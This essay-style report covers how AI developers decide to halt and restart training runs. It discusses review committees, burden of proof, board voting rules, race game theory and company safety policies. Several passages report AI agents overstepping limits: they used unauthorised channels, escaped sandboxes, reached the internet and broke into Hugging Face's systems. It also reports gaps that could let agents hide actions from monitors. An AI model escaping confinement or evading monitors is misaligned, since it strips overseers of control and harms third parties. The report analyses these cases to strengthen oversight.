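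Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, disliked the idea of withholding results but agreed to follow the majority. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had reported in March that fission releases neutrons. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, because American newspapers had covered related work. In April his team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The Columbia physicists saw no point in holding back alone and published too. That same month, two groups of German scientists alerted their government to the possibilities of uranium.

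One refusal, Joliot-Curie's, was enough to end the agreement. He may have been wrong about the danger, but he had no assurance that others would stay silent if he did, and he risked losing credit for the discovery.

Secrecy worked better once an institution dealt with both problems. In June 1940, Americans published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. That summer Gregory Breit organised a committee through the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers that might have military uses. Authors agreed to hold back sensitive work, and the journals recorded when each paper arrived so that its authors could claim credit later. *Physical Review* printed some of these papers in 1946.

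In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

AI companies have no equivalent of the journal editors, since they can post findings on their own websites. But only a few companies have models that can make such discoveries, so there are fewer people to persuade.

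### Review committees that sign, log and revisit

AI developers could start with the model of Breit's committee and add the kind of record-keeping and time limits found in American secrecy rules. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information required officials to mark each newly classified document with who had classified it, why, and when the secrecy should end. A US secrecy order on a patent application lasts at most a year unless the government renews it.

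A disclosure-review committee could work the same way. For each finding, members would sign separate decisions on whether to reveal its existence, what details to release, who should get them and when. Dissenters would add their reasons, so that nobody later mistook a 12 to 6 vote for unanimity. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI do not name anyone responsible for the restriction or give a date for reviewing it.

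Some members should come from outside the companies, which have reasons to hide embarrassing findings and advertise impressive ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a possible model. Its 21 members serve as individuals and advise on how to disclose a break, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. But the group can review only what it receives, and its November assessment covers only the lattice papers.

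The log should also include searches that found nothing. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, wants laboratories to publish failed attacks because they help people judge which codes to trust. Publishing them would also save attackers some wasted effort, but defenders probably gain more.

A committee can prove later what it knew and when, without revealing it now, by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the record. Once the record is public, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on Anthropic's main lattice paper, posted a hash of its title on 29 November, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning. People can guess a short title by hashing likely candidates until one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before computing the hash prevents this. If OpenAI had logged incidents this way, Australia could have checked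 when the company learned of the Medicare breach.

Each restriction also needs a review date, and some will last for years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their own codes by mid-2027, but US agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for many others, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The committee should meet before the review date if someone else publishes the weakness or attackers start to use it.

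Frequent reviews carry their own risk because a disclosure cannot be undone. In the earlier example of five members with independent errors, a majority wrongly approves a harmful disclosure with probability 0.03. If they vote again every three months for two years, with fresh errors each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval in the eight votes is 0.22. This is the unilateralist's curse, with repeated votes in place of several people. Requiring four votes out of five lowers that chance to 0.02. The stricter rule has an 18% chance of blocking a useful disclosure at any one meeting, and a 3% chance of blocking it at two in a row.

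If the committee misses a review date, the restriction should stay in place, since nobody could reverse an automatic release. But someone with authority over the companies should hear about the missed date. Congress is one candidate. Hours before the lattice papers came out, two members of the House of Representatives asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials.

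## Deciding to halt a training run

A company can restart a halted training run, so it can make the decision in stages. There are usually four. The first is a warning, such as an alert from monitoring software or an engineer's report of odd behaviour. Someone then decides whether to stop the run for a few hours so that staff can investigate. After the investigation, someone decides whether to resume the run.

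The evidence may be inconclusive at every step, and the result then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

| Step | If worried people must prove danger | If people who want to continue must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Managers hear of a concern once somebody can show that it is serious | Managers hear of every breach of the rules that nobody can explain |
| Temporary stop | The run continues until staff confirm the danger | The run stops unless staff rule out the danger in time |
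| Investigation | Staff fix the fault they found | Staff also find out why the model behaved as it did |
| Choice to resume | The run restarts unless someone shows that it is still dangerous | The run stays stopped until someone shows that it is safe enough |

Suppose monitoring software raises 100 alerts, ten of which are real dangers. Within half an hour, staff correctly identify half of the real dangers and half of the false alarms, and remain unsure about the other 50 alerts. If a run stops unless staff can clear the alert, they stop runs for all ten dangers and for 45 false alarms. If a run continues unless staff can confirm the danger, they miss five real dangers but make no needless stops. Staff have the same information in both cases. Stopping is the better default if a missed danger does more than nine times as much damage as a needless stop, a condition that is easily met when the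 stop lasts only a few hours.

Deciding whether to resume is harder because a needless halt may by then waste weeks. Suppose a longer investigation settles all but ten of the 50 unclear alerts, leaving one real danger and nine false alarms. The odds are the same as before. But if a long halt does 100 times as much damage as a brief stop, keeping those runs stopped makes sense only if a missed danger does more than 900 times as much damage as a brief stop. A body might therefore reasonably ask for more evidence to extend a halt than to begin one.

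There is still a good argument for leaving the burden of proof on the developer, because it controls the evidence. Its staff have much more reason to finish an awkward investigation if a run stays stopped until they can explain what happened than if it restarts by default. The burden can also shift without anyone proposing it, as it did in the teleconference before the *Challenger* launch.

### OpenAI's halts from July to October 2026

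The Hugging Face incident began in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. This warning led to no action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next warning did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

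That next warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the following day, closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways around the restrictions, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after another alert, and connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

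The early-July restart seems to have depended on whether the service was secure and working again. Nobody had to explain why the agents had overloaded it, and the people who could have helped were in a different team. A rule that kept the evaluations stopped until staff understood the agents' behaviour would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

After 19 July, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It then reviewed this work item by item to decide what could restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

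A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that Astra had met the threshold, but OpenAI wrote only of "preliminary evidence" that it may have. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because it could not rule out a Critical-level ability, so the burden of proof was on anyone who thought the model was safe.

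On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had told reporters earlier that month that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

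OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks. The company said it would first use smaller runs to study how models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It gave no date for the large run and no score that the smaller runs had to reach. Press accounts of the October restart do not mention this run. The large run that METR is to examine for OpenAI may or may not be the same one.

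The widest halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model involved, although the training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

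| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Evaluation runs, then research work in which frontier models could run code or might reach the internet | Review of each piece of work under new security controls |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The July incident and Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Securing and testing research systems, wider monitoring |
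| Largest planned run, still on hold on 26 August | The same | One future run | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards from smaller runs |
| 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet | All training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on the system by testers |

In September, OpenAI had a clearer reason to stop because it had written a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once an agent had reached it, the managers' argument for continuing no longer held, so they didn't have to agree on how dangerous this was.

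It is much less clear who made these decisions. Neither of OpenAI's August posts names a person or committee that ordered a stop or approved a restart, and Business Standard's account of September quotes only a corporate "we". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, the Safety Advisory Group only advises leadership, which makes the decisions. In August, OpenAI promised clearer internal rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It says that the advisory group "may" review such decisions, but doesn't specify who makes them when the group does not review them.

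OpenAI has now halted training several times even though this set back its research, which is a stronger record than most safety promises have. It still falls short of Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard for a credible stop, because it has not published who can order one or what measurable threshold would trigger it.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's August rules put the burden of proof for a temporary stop on the people who want to continue. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

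The word "conclusively" matters when the teams disagree. If the researchers think the alert is false but the security staff are unsure, the alert has not been conclusively cleared, so the run should stop. One doubter can therefore pause a run, but only after the software has raised an alert. This rule is less likely to cause needless stops than one that lets any employee stop any run for any reason.

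The rule also has drawbacks. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. OpenAI did not report in its August posts how often the alerts are false, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule would interrupt harmless work.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used that same incident to improve its monitors, and the next incident may look different.

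The September incident was a better test because nobody had rehearsed it. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were confused about whether it should have stopped at all. Business Standard reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long.

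The problem was detected, but the software failed to stop the run by default. Staff seem to have taken this failure as a possible sign that the run was allowed to continue, which put the burden of proof back on whoever wanted to stop it.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that makes stopping the default in its software. Each research job needs an identification number, and the computers running the models check with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. After a person or monitoring system orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every job loses its permission if Control Room itself fails. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. Control Room removes confusion about whether a stop has taken effect, but a person or monitor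 still has to order it.

### What has to be true before a run restarts

Developers have said much more about when they will stop than about when they will restart. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several weeks earlier it had restored limited staff access to the long-task model it had withdrawn. Its main published evidence was another replay, in which it reran a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. OpenAI found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

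The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that OpenAI made this decision using a standard it had never published. It also calls the company's rule for a "Critical" model circular. Under that rule, development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", but nobody outside the company knows what that standard is. The Safety and Security Committee could follow the procedure perfectly without telling the public anything about how safe the model was.

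The objection is strong, though OpenAI has since become more specific. In its August posts, it requires isolated test environments and monitoring of every training run in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools, but it doesn't state how well these safeguards must work. The September conditions had the same weakness. OpenAI promised to confirm that the gap was closed, which was a test it could fail, but it also promised to carry out further attacks on its own system without saying what result would be acceptable.

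In those attacks, teams of AI agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training. It said afterwards that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That would have been a reasonable condition for resuming if OpenAI had announced it beforehand. Because it didn't, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met a standard it had already set or just described the result it got.

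Outside checking was also limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

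The Alignment Forum post reports a literature search, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude, that found almost no numerical conditions for resuming a run, though such a search could easily miss some. The closest proposal it found, from Jonas Schuett and a co-author, Alaga, sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping. For example, a body might halt a run when it estimates the probability of danger at 10% and resume only when the estimate falls below 5%. This gap would prevent small changes in the estimate from repeatedly stopping and restarting the run. Someone would still have to specify what evidence would justify the lower estimate.

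### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the halt

A rule for halting often combines two questions. The two in OpenAI's framework are whether a model has reached the "Critical" threshold and whether the safeguards during development are good enough. Suppose three board members agree to halt a run if the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, and then vote as follows.

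| Member | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board contradicts itself even though each member is consistent. It would be on record as finding that the model is over the threshold, that the safeguards are inadequate, and that these two facts together require a halt, yet it would also have decided to continue the run. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later studied it as the discursive dilemma.

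In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that changing how votes are counted can't fully solve the problem. No method can always give complete and consistent group judgements, whatever consistent opinions the members hold, while also treating all members alike and deciding every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A board must therefore give up at least one of these requirements, and the simplest way is not to hold a separate vote on one of the questions.

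The group can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, which would stop the run above, or vote only on the conclusion, which would let it continue. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the two methods in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), using the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. They found that voting on the premises is always better if the group has to be right for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the premises is still better in most cases, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes better.

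A calculation for the halting rule shows both results. It assumes that each member is right 70% of the time on each question, that errors are independent, and that all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely.

| Members and method | Missed dangers (both premises true) | Needless halts (one premise true) | Needless halts (neither true) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
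| 3, voting on premises | 39% | 17% | 5% | 80.7% |
| 3, voting on conclusion | 51% | 11% | 2% | 80.9% |
| 11, voting on premises | 15% | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| 11, voting on conclusion | 53% | 1% | 0% | 86% |

With three members, voting on the conclusion is very slightly more accurate overall than voting on the premises, but it misses many more real dangers. A member who is right 70% of the time on each premise gets both right only 49% of the time, so each member is more likely than not to oppose a justified halt. Adding members then makes the board slightly less likely to approve one. Even if only one case in 50 is dangerous, and exactly one premise is true in all the others, a board of three does less damage by voting on the premises as long as a missed danger is more than about 21 times as bad as a needless halt.

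Making the right decision for the right reasons also matters more for a halt than for many other decisions, because the reasons determine what has to change before the run resumes. If board members agree to stop but not on why, one may want a new safeguard, another may want a new test, and nobody may be able to say when the halt should end.

The main drawback of voting on premises is that members can manipulate it. Member B, who thinks the safeguards are adequate and opposes the halt, can prevent it by falsely denying that the model has crossed the threshold. If everyone who opposes the halt answers "no" to both questions, the result is the same as a vote on the conclusion. Answering falsely is harder if members have to sign their answers and cite the tests behind them.

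The wording of the premises also sets the burden of proof. Member B may have answered "no" to the second question because no test had proved that the safeguards were inadequate. If the chair had asked whether any test had shown that the safeguards were adequate, B might have answered "no" on the same evidence and would then have supported the halt. A board should therefore agree on the wording before it sees the results. It could also vote separately on the conclusion and, if that vote conflicts with the votes on the premises, keep the run stopped briefly while members examine the question that divides them.

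### What companies have promised

Most companies' published rules are too vague for a board to vote on in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

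The frameworks were especially weak on the decision to go ahead or stop. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that limit, a board has no agreed threshold to compare its risk estimate with. Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rule.

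The difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain these low scores. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on risk governance, where the median was only 20%. Governance largely means writing down who decides, which other industries have done for decades. But companies may have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a court would have difficulty finding a violation if the company had promised only to "consider" a pause.

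Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's 2026 halts went further in some respects than its framework required, since the September halt covered all of its most capable models after one agent escaped. But such a decision depends on whoever is in charge at the time, and a successor could lawfully decide the opposite.

### A board that must vote to continue

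*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a more complete procedure for a very different kind of project. It considers how the US government might run a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run at once by contacting only one designated person, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would have no dealings with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The US president could order a stop through the same person.

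A short stop would be easy to start, but a longer one would need more senior approval, as the costs in the earlier example suggest it should. The employee might have to justify the stop to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board the final decision on whether to resume.

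The technical team must then present a safety case to the board before training resumes. It must do the same before training starts, between the main stages of training, before staff use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems. If the team can't make the case, the project doesn't continue, even if the only reason is that nobody yet knows how to show that such a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this makes pauses likely.

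The board would decide minor, reversible questions, such as a change to reporting rules, by simple majority. Decisions whose consequences may be permanent, including resuming a halted run, would need a larger majority. If a board of five needs four votes to resume, a run stays stopped when only three members vote to restart it, whereas if the board needed four votes to halt, a run would continue when only three voted to stop it. Requiring four votes to resume also lets two members keep a harmless run stopped. If each of the five is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the board would block a safe restart 47% of the time.

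Another worry is that an employee could sabotage the developer by repeatedly stopping runs while claiming to be concerned about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore offers a weaker version in which staff request a stop and the risk team must answer quickly, but prefers the stronger version if a dangerous model could cause irreversible harm within hours. Factories have long given workers similar powers. Workers on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop the line when they see a fault, and having to explain a stop soon afterwards discourages abuse.

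The proposal assumes an act of Congress that gives the board binding authority, and a single project with no domestic competitors. A company could immediately adopt the staff-triggered stop and the larger majority for restarting. A body of several companies would at least need contracts to do the same, and its members would also have to worry about rivals that kept training during the halt.

### Committees that stop clinical trials

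Medicine has long used committees to help decide whether to stop something potentially harmful. Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee of doctors, statisticians and sometimes ethicists who have no stake in the result. During the trial, they see how patients on each treatment are doing, information that the company sponsoring the trial and the doctors running it normally don't have. They recommend whether to continue, but formally the sponsor usually makes the final decision.

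The statisticians set stopping limits before the trial begins, which prevents people from moving a limit to suit the results. The limits also account for repeated checks, which raise the risk of a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the committee checks the data five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk is about 14%. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution that keeps the overall risk at 5%. With five checks, their limit at the first check requires a result that chance would produce in only about one in 200,000 trials, and the limit loosens to about one in 24 by the last check. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

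The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows the value of an independent monitoring committee. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. Investigators stopped both drugs in 1989 on the committee's advice. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, the measure doctors relied on, but they made patients more likely to die. An AI model could similarly score well on safety tests and still be dangerous in use.

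An AI developer could copy the trial committee's independence, its access to raw results and its practice of fixing limits in advance, but the statistics would be harder to copy. The committee compares deaths among hundreds of treated patients with deaths among hundreds of untreated ones. A training run has no untreated group, and the harm that a board most wants to prevent may never have happened before. The board therefore has to count lesser events, such as attempts to get around a restriction, without knowing how well they predict a disaster.

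A model may also learn to conceal behaviour that its training penalises, whereas patients don't hide their symptoms because a committee is counting them. Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their visible reasoning. A limit on some measure of misbehaviour is therefore most useful if engineers do not also train the model to score well on that measure.

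Trial committees typically meet every few months, while OpenAI's agents went from finding login details for Hugging Face to running their own code on its servers in about a day. An independent committee is too slow to make the initial decision to halt a run, which is better left to software and on-call staff. It is much better suited to deciding whether the run should resume.

Even an imperfect limit might have helped in 2026. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, using better monitors than it had during the run. It found that attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the model's tools had become more common as the run went on. A company that tracked this rate during training and had agreed beforehand on the level at which to stop could have halted such a run weeks before any agent reached another company's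 servers.

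## Rival interests and whether a joint decision holds

Even when a group of AI developers correctly judges a danger and votes to halt training, the halt can fail because each company has to stop its own chips and may gain by letting them run.

### One halt, two games

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to halt a risky kind of training or race ahead with it. Each values a joint halt at 3, a joint race at 1 and halting alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, perhaps because the winner takes the market, these are the payoffs, with A's first:

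| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A's payoff is 1 higher if it races, whatever company B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would prefer that both halt. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt doesn't change the outcome, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

Now suppose the training is so dangerous that racing alone is worth only 2:

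| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now halt if B halts and race if B races. This is an assurance game, in which both the joint halt and the joint race are stable, and trust decides between them. If A thinks B will halt with probability *q*, halting is worth 3*q* to A. Racing is worth R*q* + (1 − *q*), where R is the value of racing alone. When R is below 3, A should halt if:

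$$q > \frac{1}{4-R}$$

If R is 2, A must think B is more likely than not to halt, and if R rises to 2.9, A must be 91% sure of it.

Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. Suppose six companies play the second game, and a single company racing is enough to deprive the rest of the benefit of halting. To halt, each company must think it more likely than not that all five others will halt too. If those five choose independently and are equally likely to halt, each must be more than 87% likely to do so.

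Companies in an assurance game mainly need evidence that the others have stopped, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for racing. A fine of 2 for racing while the other company halts would turn the first table into the second. Repetition can also help. If each company will race permanently once the other breaks a halt, a company that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the halt can hold as long as the chance of each further round is above one in three. This only works if companies can detect a breach and the first breach doesn't decide the race.

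The two companies may also disagree about which game they are in. If A values racing alone at 4 and B values it at 2, A will race, and B will race too because it knows A will. So one company that doubts the danger can undo a halt that all the others want. Showing that company the evidence could help preserve the halt more than another vote would.

### When a catastrophe would hit everyone

The second table lowers only one number, but a real catastrophe would hurt both companies whoever caused it. Suppose the first table applies, except that both companies lose an amount D whenever at least one of them races. If A is sure that B will race, A still gets 1 more by racing, however large D is, because halting would not prevent the loss. If A isn't sure, it should halt when *q*, the chance that B will halt, is greater than 1/D. With a loss of 10, any chance above 10% is enough. A greater danger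 therefore reduces how much A must trust B before halting, but A always needs some trust.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe. Standard theory advises companies to delay a risky investment, since waiting is worth more when mistakes do more damage, but in this model the fear of coming second removes that advantage.

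Both calculations assume that A's racing adds nothing to a danger B has already created. If A's racing would add an expected loss of more than 1, A should halt whatever B does. Such a loss is plausible for some dangers, since two companies whose agents can escape their test environments are presumably more dangerous than one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the laboratories in the first table. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a similar picture of the race between countries, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Nobody can measure these payoffs, but companies' beliefs about them affect the outcome more than the true figures do. An executive who keeps telling colleagues that they are in a prisoner's dilemma gives them a reason to behave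 as if they were.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Real companies can also cut corners to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

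A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When everybody knows everybody's capability, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

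$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up could profitably overtake it by taking fewer precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
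|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does information. A team that knows it is weak takes safety risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information have less reason to take such risks, and the race is always safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, telling every team everything can be safer than letting each know only its own strength. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% if teams know everything and 78% if each knows only its own strength.

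This complicates the case for pooling evidence. The information in the model is about who is ahead, whereas a body of developers needs to know what is dangerous. But rivals learn both from a report that a new AI system can break into a well-defended network. A neutral evaluator could reduce the problem by describing the danger and its cause without revealing whose system it was or how well it scored.

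The model leaves out much that could change the result. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams might know only roughly how capable their rivals are, or feel more hostile to some rivals than to others. A participant in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that an unsafe system may not work well enough to win, so teams would need some safety anyway. Another suggestion there was to add a government regulator. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, the risk instead falls on the developer that skimps on safety, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful.

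*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove human participants toward unsafe development, which fits the model's account of teams that know they are weak. If companies behave similarly, the members of a developer body should worry most about the member that a halt would leave in last place.

### Anthropic's changed promise

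In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy that separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

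Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training would not help anyone while competitors moved ahead quickly. Anthropic adds in its policy that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. The company also said that testing often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done little.

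This reasoning is sound for a company that expects its rivals to race and thinks its own restraint would not make the world safer. But the old promise could have made rivals more willing to halt, by assuring them that at least one competitor would stop. A promise to halt if named rivals halted too would have kept some of that assurance without committing Anthropic to halt alone. The condition about leading the race gives rivals much less assurance, because several companies can each believe that another is ahead.

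Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, welcomed its emphasis on openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed point at which the company must stop, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic later delayed a training run, though no promise required it to. In November 2026 it postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. It will extend the halt if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Outsiders can't check that condition because Anthropic has published no measure of "satisfied".

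The length of the delay shows roughly how long a company will hold back alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose six weeks and stay competitive, but it could not expect to do so after losing a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the benefit of gaining "an extra year or two" for safety research, and a delay that long would require the other companies to take part.

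### The proposals of September to November 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace but ruled out a general halt. He proposed three steps. Each company would first admit outside evaluators, because they could verify the later steps. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. He preferred regulation to a voluntary deal because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime.

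He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, the Los Angeles Times reports. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a full pause the hardest. He thought each side would give up little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." If he is right, the great powers are closer to the second payoff table than to the first when the slowdown is modest.

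Sam Altman agreed about the pace but wrote that OpenAI did not need "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He added that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements. He accepted that safety cases and monitoring would slow the company down but thought they were worth the delay. Business Today reports that he also told employees an industry body would have to form without the US government leading it.

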